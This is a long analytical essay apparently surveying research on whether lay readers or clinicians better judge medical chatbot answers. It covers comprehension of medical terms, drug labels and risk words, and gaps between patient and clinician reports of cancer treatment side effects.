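| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
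| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The paper's conclusion that lay people rated the chatbots about equally well is true of trust, but not of actionability, meaning whether the advice gave clear steps to take. Lay people's actionability ratings put the chatbots in the same order as the physicians' accuracy ratings, with a wider gap between first and last (0.71 points against 0.54). Lay people's ratings for ease of understanding put the chatbots in the opposite order.

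The trust question was unlikely to show differences between the three chatbots, because they all sound more reliable than the example of unreliable-sounding advice in the instructions, "Herbal tea cures heart attack." Lay people were told to judge whether the advice sounded reliable and believable, so a fluent answer with a subtle error would deserve a high mark. A high mark therefore isn't evidence that the reader failed to check the facts.

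The two groups' ratings of individual answers were only loosely related. Lay trust rose with the physicians' accuracy scores for Gemini's answers (correlation 0.47) but hardly at all for Claude's (0.12) or ChatGPT's (0.03). None of the nine correlations between a lay rating and the physicians' harm score was statistically significant. Lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate (−0.37). Simplifying answers to please lay graders might therefore remove some of the content that physicians value.

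These correlations could only have reached roughly 0.5 even if the two groups had thought alike, because each panel's average ratings had a reliability of about 0.5. Gemini's 0.47 is close to that limit, while ChatGPT's 0.03 is far below it. The lay raters were students or graduates with an average age of about 25. Most of the physicians were still in specialist training, and some worked in fields far from general practice, such as radiology.

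Lay people can also trust a chatbot much less than they trust doctors. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated replies to messages from people with cancer. The panel trusted the chatbot's replies about as much as the physicians' when the messages called for general patient education. But for messages about medical decisions, the panel judged the chatbot's replies not trustworthy or only slightly trustworthy in 49% of ratings, compared with 7% for the physicians' replies. The panel also found the chatbot's replies on decisions much less complete, so it may have been reacting more to missing information than to mistakes.

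### Bias, where lay people object more often

Pfohl and colleagues found the largest gap in the other direction. They compiled EquityMedQA, a collection of medical questions designed to draw out biased answers, and had people grade the answers of Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google. The comparison with lay people used a mixed set: 140 ordinary medical questions and 100 deliberately provocative ones, many with a prejudiced premise. Eleven physicians, nine health equity specialists and 262 American consumers judged whether each answer was biased. For the 238 answers that all three groups rated, the results were:

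| | Physicians | Equity specialists | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers biased by majority vote | 1.7% | 8.0% | 21.0% |
| Individual ratings that reported bias | 8% | 22% | 43% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Randolph's kappa, as published | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Consumers hardly agreed on which answers were biased (alpha 0.02). The 21% in the first row therefore shows that they report bias readily, but it is weak evidence that those particular answers were biased, or that lay people see bias that physicians miss.

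The consumers' Randolph's kappa of 0.52, which seems to contradict this, is probably an error. With bias reported in 43% of ratings, two people rating at random would agree about 51% of the time. An alpha of 0.02 corresponds to only slightly more agreement, about 52%, which gives a Randolph's kappa of about 0.04. The published 0.52 looks like the percent agreement, uncorrected for chance. The same calculation gives almost exactly the published values for physicians and equity specialists, so only the consumers' column seems to be affected.

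The majority figure of 21% is also lower than the roughly 40% expected if three consumers each reported bias at random 43% of the time. This is probably because minor and significant bias are separate options in the majority vote. If one consumer called an answer slightly biased, another significantly biased and a third unbiased, there would be no majority for bias, even though two of the three had reported it.

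How often lay people reported bias depended heavily on who was rating. People aged 18 to 24 reported it in 68% of their ratings, compared with 22% for people over 65. Black participants reported it in 59% of their ratings and white participants in 37%. The researchers recruited consumers to match the American population by age and ethnicity, but a developer who hired students to rate the same answers would have found a much higher rate.

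The physicians may still have been wrong. Most of them missed the misconception about skin thickness in a separate set of answers, and Pfohl and colleagues had no independent standard for checking anyone's verdict. A young Black woman who objects to a stereotype may have noticed something real that an older white reader overlooked, and the low agreement between consumers doesn't rule that out.

### Graders with more and less medical training

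If graders simply became stricter as they learned more medicine, specialists would mark below other doctors. De Cristofaro, Zorzi and colleagues (2025), in *When AI speaks like a specialist*, found the reverse. They collected 25 common questions from patients with inflammatory bowel disease, a group of long-term conditions that includes Crohn's disease. ChatGPT and experienced specialists answered them, and 12 gastroenterologists rated the answers blind. The six who specialised in the disease gave an average of 4.44 for accuracy, and the six who didn't gave 3.96. The specialists also gave higher marks for reliability, clarity and actionability. (The paper's discussion describes the specialists as the more critical group, which contradicts its own results.)

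A specialist may recognise that an unfamiliar-sounding claim is correct, while a general gastroenterologist isn't sure and gives it a 3 or a 4. But the published averages combine ChatGPT's answers with the human ones, so the specialists may partly have been rewarding advice from their colleagues. The study had no lay raters, and there is little reason to assume that the pattern extends to people with no training.

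*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared evaluators at three levels of experience, who read the same 70 chatbot answers to questions about drug treatment. The beginner found factual errors in 45.7% of the answers, the advanced evaluator in 32.9% and the expert in 55.7%. Their agreement on which answers contained errors was poor (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49).

When the same evaluators chose between the chatbot's answer and a physician's, they agreed almost perfectly (0.94) and preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time. Choosing the better of two answers is evidently much easier than finding the errors in one, but someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom usually has only one answer.

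Experience didn't help doctors recognise AI writing either. The gastroenterologists picked out ChatGPT's answer only 33% of the time. In one experiment by Shekar and colleagues, lay people identified the source of an answer about half the time, no better than guessing, and were as confident when wrong as when right.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

The studies differ in the model they tested, in what they asked lay people and in the faults the answers contained:

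| Study | Source of the answers | What lay people judged | Main faults | Lay verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armbruster and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, 2023 | Helpfulness and empathy | Medical errors, often subtle | Rated flagged answers as highly as others |
| Shekar and colleagues | GPT-3 | Validity and trust | Inaccurate or doubtful advice | Rejected 13% of low-accuracy answers |
| *Faithful or Just Plausible?* | Three chatbots from 2025 | Trust, actionability and clarity | Mostly missing content | Separated the chatbots on actionability but barely on trust |
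| Denecke and Gabarron | Replies written to order, 2025 | Accuracy | Deliberate errors, some obvious | Rejected 58% of inaccurate replies |
| Pfohl and colleagues | Med-PaLM 2 | Bias | Unfair treatment of groups | Reported bias five times as often as physicians |

The age of the models doesn't explain the conflict, because GPT-3 and Med-PaLM 2 are both old, yet lay people were lenient towards one and severe towards the other. Lay people could still catch a smaller share of the errors in newer models, because as chatbots stop making obvious mistakes, the errors that remain will tend to be ones that only a specialist would spot. None of these studies tests this, since none gave lay people serious errors that a recent chatbot had made by itself.

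Lay people's judgments seem to depend a good deal on what researchers ask. Someone rating helpfulness or trust has nowhere to report an error and may not be looking for one. Lay people objected much more often when researchers asked directly whether a reply was accurate or biased. But Shekar and colleagues also asked directly, and their participants still called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid. A direct question seems to help only when lay people can see the fault.

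Whether lay people notice a fault therefore also depends on what kind it is. Most adults know that "heartburn is never dangerous" is an overstatement, but hardly anyone outside medicine knows about gallstones over 3 cm. Recognising bias such as a stereotype takes no medical training, and people who have been stereotyped may be better at it than a physician.

Even so, consumers objected more often than physicians on the part of the bias rubric closest to clinical correctness, whether an answer was inaccurate for some groups of people. Estimated from the published agreement figures, physicians reported this in about 0.4% of their ratings and consumers in between 5% and 10%, depending on whether the figure in the kappa column is actually a kappa. It seems unlikely that consumers found ten times as many real medical inaccuracies as physicians did.

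Pfohl and colleagues suggest that consumers may report bias as a precaution when a question is beyond their expertise. This fits the low agreement among consumers, since people who object out of caution will object to different answers. Lay people are not always this cautious, because Shekar's participants rejected only 5% of the high-accuracy answers. Pfohl's task probably encouraged caution, since the rubric listed six kinds of bias with examples, and people asked to find bias after reading such a list will tend to find some.

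The physicians worked from the same list but rated a median of 344 items each, typically spending about a minute on each one. The consumers rated three answers each, typically in 13 minutes, or about four minutes per answer. A physician on her three hundredth answer may well miss something that a fresh reader notices, whatever their training. Pfohl and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible reason why their procedure missed known problems. A fair test would give both groups the same small number of answers.

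On this evidence, lay people catch some obvious errors but miss most of those that take specialist knowledge to spot. The two direct estimates of d, the share of wrong answers that users catch, are 13% and 58%. The first is probably too low, because some of the "wrong" answers were only doubtful. The second is probably too high for everyday use, because several of the errors were crude and participants were told to look for them. Someone with a headache, hoping it's nothing serious, has less reason to be suspicious than someone taking a survey about accuracy.

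### What ratings leave out about acts

The estimates of d also assume that people act on their verdicts, but a person can accept an answer and still do something sensible. Shekar's participants said they would tend to follow the low-accuracy advice (3.85 out of 5) and to seek medical attention (3.66). Someone who does both may have a doctor correct the error within a day or two, though a needless visit has its own downsides. The harm also depends on the advice. Following a wrong answer that ends in "see a doctor today" is much safer than following one that ends in "rest and drink more water", but an average score for willingness to follow advice doesn't distinguish between them.

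Rejecting an answer isn't always safe either. In the survey by Denecke and Gabarron, 30% of participants rejected one of the accurate replies about a feverish child. How much harm that could cause depends on what the reply advised. Parents who reject advice to go to hospital may endanger the child, while those who reject advice that they can safely wait may only lose an evening.

The participants in these studies also had little at stake. Most were judging answers to somebody else's question or imagining symptoms they didn't have. The ten Italians wrote their own questions, but about imagined screening scenarios. A parent with a feverish child might read more carefully than a survey participant, or might accept the first reassuring sentence, and we can't tell which from survey answers.

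The studies provide even less evidence about m, the share of correct answers that still lead to a wrong act. In several, lay people rated whether an answer was easy to understand, and they nearly always said it was. Shekar's participants gave the AI answers about 4.5 out of 5 for understanding. But nobody asked them to explain the answer's advice, so someone who confidently misread it would have counted as understanding it.

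The hoarse man who took "see a doctor if it persists" as permission to wait would have rated the answer valid, trustworthy and easy to understand, and would have truthfully said he planned to follow it.

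## How lay readers understood medical information before chatbots

Long before chatbots, researchers detected confident misreadings like the hoarse man's by showing people a medical phrase, a medicine bottle or a side-effect warning and asking what it meant or what they would do. Clinicians considered the texts correct, so people's errors are the best older evidence on m, the share of correct answers that lead to a wrong act. The evidence is indirect because most of these studies recorded only what people understood, not what they then did.

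### Medical words

In 1970, C. M. Boyle compared how patients and doctors interpreted common medical terms. The 234 patients, all attending a Glasgow outpatient clinic for the first time, chose definitions from lists and the positions of organs from drawings. Arthritis was familiar to 86% of them but diarrhoea to only 37%, and 77% could place the intestines but only 20% the stomach. Mistakes like these can distort the questions people ask as well as their understanding of the answers. For example, someone who tells a chatbot about stomach pain may mean pain elsewhere in the abdomen.

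Harendza, Münter and colleagues (2021), in *General population's knowledge about the anatomical locations of organs and medical terms*, gave most of the same questions to 537 people on the streets of Hamburg. The Hamburg participants did better than the Glasgow patients on four of the eight organs, including the stomach, but on only two of the seven terms, jaundice and diarrhoea. Translation may partly explain the gain on those two terms, because the everyday German words, *Gelbsucht* and *Durchfall*, mean roughly "yellow sickness" and "falling through", which nearly describe the conditions. The Hamburg sample was also well educated and included some people with health-related jobs. The public doesn't seem to have learned much medical vocabulary from half a century of schooling and, more recently, the internet.

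Readers can see when a medical term is unfamiliar, but they may not notice when a doctor uses an ordinary word in a special sense. Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*, mostly tested ordinary words used this way. They surveyed 215 adults without medical or nursing training at the Minnesota State Fair. Participants said whether some phrases meant good or bad news, and wrote down what they thought the doctor meant by others.

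| Phrase | What the doctor means | Understood correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening results are "negative" | No cancer found | 96% |
| Chest X-ray was "unremarkable" | Nothing wrong | 80% |
| Tumor is "progressing" | The cancer is getting worse | 79% |
| Nodes are "positive" | The cancer has spread | 67% |
| Neuro exam is "grossly intact" | Broadly normal | 41% |
| "Bugs" in the urine | A urinary infection | 29% |
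| X-ray findings were "quite impressive" | Usually bad news | 21% |
| "Febrile" | Feverish | 9% |
| "Occult" infection | A hidden infection | 2% |

More people associated the term "occult infection" with a curse than knew what it meant. Under half understood what "impressive" meant when used to describe an X-ray, which is worse than random guessing.

The volunteers had walked into a university research building, and 65% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with about 35% of Americans. The general public might therefore do worse, although people in the sample with graduate degrees did significantly better on only two of the 13 phrases. Understanding of some words may be improving. In a British study from 2001, only 52% of participants knew that a progressing tumour was bad news. Gotlieb and colleagues suspect that COVID tests have since taught people what "positive" and "negative" mean.

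A clinician grading a chatbot's answer would probably object to "febrile" but might well accept "progressing" because it doesn't seem like jargon to her. This matters in practice because many people now ask chatbots to explain their test results.

Plainer wording helps a great deal, but some people still misunderstand it. Only 11% of the fairgoers understood "NPO", a Latin abbreviation for "nothing by mouth", while 75% understood the English version. Gotlieb and colleagues suggest telling people not to eat or drink instead. In a randomised trial with health records, *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension*, writing ten abbreviations out in full raised patients' comprehension from 62% to 95%. It did little for terms like "MI", because many patients don't know what a myocardial infarction (a heart attack) is either.

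People also tend to overrate their own understanding. Harendza and colleagues cite a study in a German hospital in which more patients claimed to know medical terms than could define them. In *Divided by a lack of common language*, a study of the words health professionals use for back pain, people who were familiar with a term did not always understand it. At least one person in every lay discussion group tried to define unfamiliar terms, usually by guessing.

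### Prescription labels

Prescription labels are among the shortest medical texts, and someone who misreads one is likely to take the wrong dose. *Patients Commonly Misunderstand Medication Instructions* (Lin, 2007) summarises a well-known 2006 study of labels by Terry Davis of Louisiana State University and colleagues. The researchers showed 395 patients at three clinics in poor areas the labels of five common medicines and asked how they would take each one. Three physicians who knew nothing about the patients marked the replies. To be marked correct, a reply had to give the right dose, timing and length of treatment.

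In the final verdicts, 374 of the 1,975 replies (19%) were incorrect, and about half of those got the dose wrong. According to MDedge's *Literacy Affects Drug Label Reading*, patients commonly thought they should give a child a tablespoon of the antibiotic amoxicillin when the label specified a teaspoon, which would triple the dose.

California Healthline's *Patient Safety* puts the share of patients who misunderstood at least one label at 46.3%. If the wrong replies had fallen on patients at random, about 65% would have made at least one mistake, so some people were clearly more prone to mistakes than others. Reading ability explains part of this:

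| Literacy | Patients | Misunderstood at least one label | Counted out the right number of pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 206 | 37.7% | 80% |
| Marginal | 114 | 51.3% | 63% |
| Low | 75 | 62.7% | 35% |

The last column comes from an extra test with a cough medicine whose label read "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily." Overall, 84% of patients could state this instruction correctly. When the researchers asked for the number of tablets to take in a day, at most about two-thirds of the whole sample counted out four. (The share is lower still if the percentages cover only those who had first stated the instruction correctly, which the published summaries leave unclear.)

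Patients can state an instruction mostly by repeating its words, but they have to work out what the words amount to before they can count out the pills. According to MDedge, the researchers cautioned that the counting test may have measured arithmetic more than reading, but a patient who can't do the sum will still take the wrong dose. The hoarse man could likewise have repeated "see a doctor if it persists" perfectly, so he would have passed a study that asked lay readers only to restate a chatbot's advice. Asking him for the date of his appointment would have caught the mistake.

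Adequate literacy does not guarantee understanding either. Of the roughly 183 patients who misunderstood a label, about 78 (more than 40%) had passed the literacy test. A developer who worried only about poor readers would overlook them.

Later researchers studied which label wordings patients misunderstand. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* (Maghroudi, van Hooijdonk and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28 studies. In one, 84% of 251 patients understood "Take with food", but only 7.6% understood a warning against taking dairy products, antacids or iron within an hour of the medicine. In another, only 22% of 37 older people worked out that one tablet every six hours means four a day. Giving actual times usually helped. In Davis's study, 90% of the patients understood a label that told them to take one tablet in the morning and one at 5 p.m.

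Findings on hourly intervals conflict. In one survey, people understood "every 8 hours" better than "3 times daily", but in another study patients understood hourly intervals less well than daily frequencies. Still, Maghroudi and colleagues conclude that explicit times, plain words and numerals make labels easier to follow, and that putting several steps in one line makes them harder to follow. Clinicians could put most of this into a rubric. Expert graders could therefore catch some of the harm they now miss by using existing research on lay readers, without recruiting lay graders.

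The 19% error rate is not an estimate of m for chatbot answers, because nobody watched these patients take their medicines, some errors would have been harmless, and clinics that mainly serve poor patients are not typical. But a much smaller m would still matter. In the earlier model, in which 10% of answers were wrong and users caught 40% of those, expert grades understated harm once m passed 4.4%. If readers misunderstood 19% of correct answers and a quarter of those misunderstandings led to harmful acts, m would be about 4.7%.

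### "Common" and "rare" side effects

European guidelines from 1999 let drug companies use five terms for how often a side effect occurs, each defined by a range. "Very common" means more than 10% of patients, "common" means 1–10%, "uncommon" means 0.1–1%, "rare" means 0.01–0.1%, and "very rare" means less than 0.01%. A clinician checking a leaflet or a chatbot's answer against these definitions would accept any side effect listed with the correct term.

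In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry tested how patients interpret the terms used for side effect frequency. They recruited 120 people taking a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, after a heart attack or heart surgery. Each patient read about one side effect, either constipation or pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas). Half were told its frequency in words and half in numbers, and all estimated their own chance of getting it.

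| Side effect | Term and official range | Rate given in numbers | Average estimate after the term | Average estimate after the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation | "Common", 1–10% | 2.5% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis | "Rare", 0.01–0.1% | 0.04% | 18.0% | 2.1% |

Patients who read "common" put their risk at more than three times the top of the official range, and those who read "rare" put it at 180 times the top. (The paper gives 18 times, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) The team had found similar overestimates in earlier experiments with imaginary prescriptions. *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients* (2002) covers four of these studies, with more than 750 people in total.

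Some of the excess may be reasonable. The patients estimated their own risk, and someone who is often constipated is right to put hers above 2.5%. They had also been taking the drug for a median of six months, so some were drawing on experience. Neither point explains why the patients given words guessed so much higher than those given numbers. But patients given numbers also overestimated their risk. Those who had just read that 4 people in 10,000 get pancreatitis put their own chance at 2.1% on average, about 50 times as high.

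Patients told that constipation was "common" were more likely than those given the number to say that the information would influence whether they kept taking the statin. Even a correct statement could harm patients if it made them overestimate the risk and, out of alarm, stop taking a useful drug.

The same misreading could protect someone who is diagnosing herself. If a chatbot told the woman with the sore calf that swelling like hers is "rarely" a blood clot, she might put the chance at nearly one in five and go to a clinic that evening. This is speculative, because the experiments were about side effects and people may read the word differently in a diagnosis. But it shows why counting misunderstandings doesn't measure m, which includes only those that lead to a wrong act.

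People may also misread a risk word without applying it to themselves. In *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples’ side‐effect expectations?*, a national survey in England, people's estimates of what risk words mean had little if any effect on whether they expected side effects.

Giving the number along with the word only partly fixes the problem. In a trial with information about a cancer drug, described by the University of York (2015), people who saw both perceived a higher risk than people who saw only numbers. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review, reports that statements such as "4 in 10,000" improved accuracy in later experiments, but only for some of the side effects tested.

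### Health literacy in the population

Older population surveys give a rough idea of how many readers are likely to struggle with medical information. Maghroudi and colleagues cite limited health literacy in 46% of Europeans, ranging from 29% in the Netherlands to 62% in Bulgaria, and in 14% of Americans. Harendza and colleagues cite 54.3% for Germany in 2017, and a 2015 British study in which 61% of people lacked the reading and number skills needed for commonly used health materials.

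Surveys define "limited" differently, so their figures don't show that Europeans are three times as likely as Americans to have trouble. The British figure depends on the materials as well as the people, so simpler leaflets would lower it even if nobody's reading improved.

The tests used in clinics differ as well. Davis and colleagues used the same 66-word reading test as Kelly and Haidet, the Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine, which converts the number of words pronounced correctly into an American school grade. They counted sixth grade or below as low literacy, seventh or eighth grade as marginal, and anything higher as adequate. The Test of Functional Health Literacy in Adults has 50 reading questions and 17 with numbers. The Newest Vital Sign has six questions about an ice cream nutrition label. Other questionnaires ask people how well they cope with health information, which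 is risky because people often think they know a term when they don't.

The ice cream test is closest to what a chatbot user has to do, because it requires people to draw a conclusion from a text. But none of the tests measures whether someone would notice the one urgent line in a long, mostly reassuring answer.

### Lay people as judges of quality

Other researchers asked lay people to judge health information rather than explain it. *DISCERN* (1999), by Charnock and colleagues, is a questionnaire that lets patients and professionals score written information about treatments. It has 15 questions and an overall rating. An expert panel drafted it. Then 15 professional health information providers and 13 self-help group members tried it on leaflets from 19 national self-help organisations.

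The researchers measured agreement on the overall rating with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Kappa was 0.53 for the expert panel, 0.40 for the information providers and 0.23 for the self-help group members. The panel's figure is not quite comparable with the others, because its members had written the questions and were rating different material. Comparing the other two groups is fairer, and the gap between them is too large to be explained by chance.

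Averaging the scores of a few raters would compensate for disagreement of this size. If we treat these kappas as intraclass correlations, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three self-help group members a reliability of 0.47, higher than the 0.40 for a single information provider.

According to *Cannabis for pain*, which used the DISCERN questionnaire to survey websites, DISCERN can't measure whether information is scientifically accurate. A leaflet could therefore score well for listing its sources and discussing the alternatives even if its medical information was wrong. Researchers now also use DISCERN to grade chatbots, and one such study, *Large language models and child mortality*, describes it as simple enough for non-experts to use without help. That seems optimistic given an inter-rater agreement (kappa) of 0.23, and Charnock and colleagues, who developed DISCERN, thought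 that patients would use it better after training.

Patients' ratings of their own medical care raise the same problem more sharply. *Patients' global ratings of their health care* (2006), by John Chang and colleagues, compared such ratings with the medical records of 236 people aged 65 or over who were at risk of declining health and enrolled in two American health plans. The researchers checked 13 months of care against 207 measures of quality, covering 22 conditions.

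The research organisation RAND (2006) reports that patients in a study it helped lead rated their care about 9 out of 10 on average but received only 55% of the care recommended for them. Patients whose doctors communicated better gave higher ratings, but the technical quality of care was not significantly related to the ratings.

This is a fairly demanding test of patients, because they had little chance of noticing what was missing. A woman whose doctor never orders a bone scan doesn't know she should have had one. Lay readers are in the same position when a chatbot's answer leaves something out. Omissions made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark.

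A much larger study, *The relationship between patients' perception of care* (Isaac, Zaslavsky and Cleary, 2010), reached a different result. It compared patient surveys with technical performance in 927 hospitals and found that hospitals that patients rated more highly also tended to do better on technical measures, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.63. Both studies can be right, because a hospital's score averages the views of many patients, so individual quirks mostly cancel out, and a well-run hospital may be good at both communication and medicine. Chang and colleagues compared individual patients, most of whom had given high marks.

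In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, lay people also agreed more closely with the physicians when ranking whole chatbots than when rating single answers. Lay ratings might therefore help someone choose between two chatbots but be nearly useless for finding a rare dangerous answer.

### Misreading a text and misjudging its quality

The studies of comprehension and the studies of judgement have opposite implications for grading. People misunderstand text that clinicians consider correct, so clinicians' marks for correctness will miss some harm. But adding lay ratings to those marks would be a poor way to find that harm, because lay people disagree about quality and may reward good communication over good medicine.

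It would be just as wrong to use the ratings to dismiss the misreadings. Citing DISCERN to defend clinician-only grading shows only that self-help group members judge leaflets inconsistently, not whether they would follow a leaflet correctly.

Davis and colleagues' study suggests a better way to divide the work. Patients said or showed what they would do after reading the label, and physicians decided whether it was right. This required no medical knowledge from the patients and spared the physicians from guessing how a lay person would read the label, which they are often bad at.

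The physicians also agreed unusually well. According to Lin, they disagreed about only 147 of the 1,975 replies, and a second panel settled those by majority vote. If the physicians marked about as many replies wrong as were wrong in the final verdicts, their Fleiss's kappa was roughly 0.84. Kappa was a little under 0.4 for the physicians who marked HealthBench answers and close to zero for the German specialists who flagged potentially harmful answers. It seems to be much easier to judge whether a patient has understood an instruction than whether advice is harmful.

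Some of that ease comes from the label, which specifies the right dose. A chatbot's answer about hoarseness provides no such standard, so clinicians would first have to agree on how soon the man should see a doctor. They would need to agree only once per question and could then grade any number of readers' responses against that decision. Drug regulators already rely on comprehension tests of this kind for some medicines sold without a prescription.

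### When readers can ask for an explanation

Someone who doesn't understand "twice daily" on a medicine bottle can ask a chatbot to explain the phrase, do the multiplication, or translate the whole label into another language. This help, which a printed label can't give, is the best reason to think that the older error rates are too high for chatbots, and it is a strong reason for technical terms. *The TouCAN Codebook*, a scheme for classifying misunderstandings between doctors and patients, draws on conversations in which the speakers always cleared up misunderstandings caused by technical jargon.

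The codebook has a separate category for everyday words with a special medical meaning. Readers are less likely to ask about these words than about terms they can tell they don't understand, such as "myocardial infarction". Someone who thinks a "progressing" tumour is good news, for example, has no reason to ask what the word means.

The label study suggests that many people who misread a text are in this second position. In 80% of the wrong replies, the patient gave an incorrect dose or frequency. Only 9% came from patients who couldn't find the instructions or admitted that they couldn't read. However, the fairgoers surveyed by Gotlieb and colleagues were generally more confident when they were right, so people have some sense of when they are guessing. These studies don't show whether slight doubt would make people type another question, because participants had nobody to ask.

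Chatbots also write differently from labels. They seldom use abbreviations like "NPO" unless the user does, and the physicians in the study by Draelos and colleagues rarely criticized the chatbots' writing. But a chatbot's answer can run to several hundred words, with the important instruction near the end. A label has room for only one or two instructions, and the patients in the study by Davis and colleagues knew that the line they were reading was the important one.

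A chatbot could also check users' understanding itself. MDedge reports that the physician Schillinger, in an editorial published with the label study, urged doctors to ask patients routinely whether they understood how to take their medicines. The pill-counting results suggest that many patients would have answered yes to "Do you understand?" and then taken the wrong number of pills. Asking the hoarse man "When will you see a doctor?" would have worked better, because his reply would have shown that he was counting from the wrong day.

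## When patients report harm that clinicians do not record

A reader can't tell from a chatbot's answer which day the hoarse man is counting from, so somebody has to ask him. Cancer researchers faced a similar problem with side effects, because clinicians' records left out much of what patients felt. Their findings are among the strongest medical evidence that expert-only reporting can miss harm, although they concern treatment rather than advice.

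### Side effects in cancer trials

In cancer trials, clinicians grade side effects on a scale called the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE). Grade 1 is mild, grade 5 is death, and 0 means the patient doesn't have the problem. Traditionally, clinicians have graded even symptoms like nausea, which only the patient can feel.

Di Maio, Gallo and colleagues (2015), in *Symptomatic Toxicities Experienced During Anticancer Treatment*, compared physicians' grades with patients' reports for 1,090 people with breast or lung cancer in Italy and Canada. After each treatment cycle, physicians filled in a form that listed six symptoms. Patients rated each symptom "not at all", "a little", "quite a bit" or "very much".

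| Symptom | Patients reported it | Physicians recorded it | Reports physicians missed | Missed when the patient said "very much" | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of appetite | 62.3% | 18.5% | 74.4% | 50.0% | 0.15 |
| Nausea | 60.0% | 44.8% | 40.7% | 25.8% | 0.34 |
| Vomiting | 26.0% | 23.5% | 47.3% | 13.0% | 0.41 |
| Constipation | 51.0% | 18.6% | 69.3% | 44.2% | 0.24 |
| Diarrhoea | 35.7% | 22.8% | 50.8% | 24.1% | 0.45 |
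| Hair loss | 50.8% | 19.1% | 65.2% | 42.7% | 0.32 |

Across the six symptoms, physicians did not record 59% of the symptoms that patients reported. When a physician did record a problem with appetite or hair, the patient had usually reported it too (86% of the time for appetite and 93% for hair).

Physicians recorded vomiting in about as many patients as reported it, but these were not all the same patients. Physicians missed nearly half of the patients who reported vomiting, and recorded it for 107 who did not. Those 107 probably differ because physicians covered the whole cycle of three or four weeks, while patients answered only for the past week, so someone who vomited on the second day could truthfully say "not at all". The shorter period can't explain the symptoms that physicians missed, since it gave patients less to report.

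Physicians may have left out symptoms that they blamed on the cancer itself. This is plausible for loss of appetite but less so for hair loss, which a doctor can also see. Some patients may have said nothing in the clinic because they assumed that the doctor already knew from the questionnaire. Physicians also seem to have missed symptoms more often when they did not expect them from the treatment. They missed nausea and vomiting more often in patients taking erlotinib, a targeted drug, than in those on chemotherapy, which is better known for causing them. They missed diarrhoea, a typical side effect of erlotinib, more often in patients on chemotherapy.

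Other studies mostly agree. Atkinson, Ryan and colleagues (2016), in *The Association between Clinician-Based Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events*, reviewed 28 comparisons and called agreement between clinicians and patients "moderate at best". A 2009 study of 100 patients had one of the better results, with kappas of 0.74 for nausea and 0.71 for diarrhoea. According to Di Maio and colleagues, the clinicians in that study knew that researchers would compare their grades with the patients' answers. This suggests that clinicians can record much more when they have a reason to ask.

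The largest recent comparison is *Concordance between clinician-reported toxicities and patient-reported symptom severity* (Filis, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Among 1,566 women, weighted kappas for agreement between clinicians and patients ranged from 0.04 to 0.37. The lowest values were for inflammation of the mouth, but the researchers had compared clinicians' grades for this with patients' answers about dry mouth, a different complaint. The result for fatigue is more convincing. Clinicians graded it lower than the patient did in 36–54% of cases.

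A more recent study gives little sign that practice has improved since these women joined their trial between 2007 and 2011. In *Symptom Monitoring in Ovarian Cancer Patients Treated with PARP Inhibitors*, Massobrio, Attianese and colleagues (2026) studied 77 women at a hospital in Turin between 2021 and 2024 and found kappas of 0 to 0.15 across 12 symptoms. Gwet's AC1 values were higher, but most still indicated poor to moderate agreement.

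In *Concordance between patient-reported outcomes and CTCAE clinician-reported toxicities during outpatient chemotherapy courses*, a study of 122 patients in routine care, the patient or the physician called a symptom severe in 28 of 2,076 assessments. They agreed that it was severe in one of those and disagreed in the other 27. Disagreement was rare overall because neither called the symptom severe in the remaining assessments. As with the German physicians' harm flags, nearly all the agreement was about the absence of a problem.

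Patients' reports sometimes make a treatment look better than clinicians' records do. *Clinician-reported symptomatic adverse events in cancer trials* reviewed 207 randomised trials and found that in 104 of them, patients' reports favoured the new treatment when clinicians' records of side effects did not. The opposite happened in 29. Patients' questionnaires often cover overall quality of life, so relief from the cancer may have outweighed the side effects.

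### What each record predicts

A symptom that clinicians miss matters more if it is linked to what later happens to the patient. In 2009, Ethan Basch and colleagues at Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York tested how patients' and clinicians' reports related to later events. They followed 163 people with lung cancer who were starting chemotherapy, 67 of whom died during the study. At clinic visits, patients rated six symptoms and their ability to function, using adapted versions of the clinicians' scales. Clinicians separately rated the same things.

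The table shows hazard ratios for death, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio of 2 means that patients who had reached the stated level died at twice the rate of those who had not.

| Level reached | By the clinician's report | By the patient's report |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate fatigue | 2.75 (1.54–4.91) | 1.46 (0.79–2.69) |
| Moderate nausea | 2.07 (1.18–3.63) | 1.27 (0.74–2.18) |
| Severe pain | 2.29 (1.39–3.78) | 2.18 (1.22–3.89) |
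| Unable to work or carry on normal activity | 6.39 (3.88–11.08) | 1.40 (0.84–2.35) |

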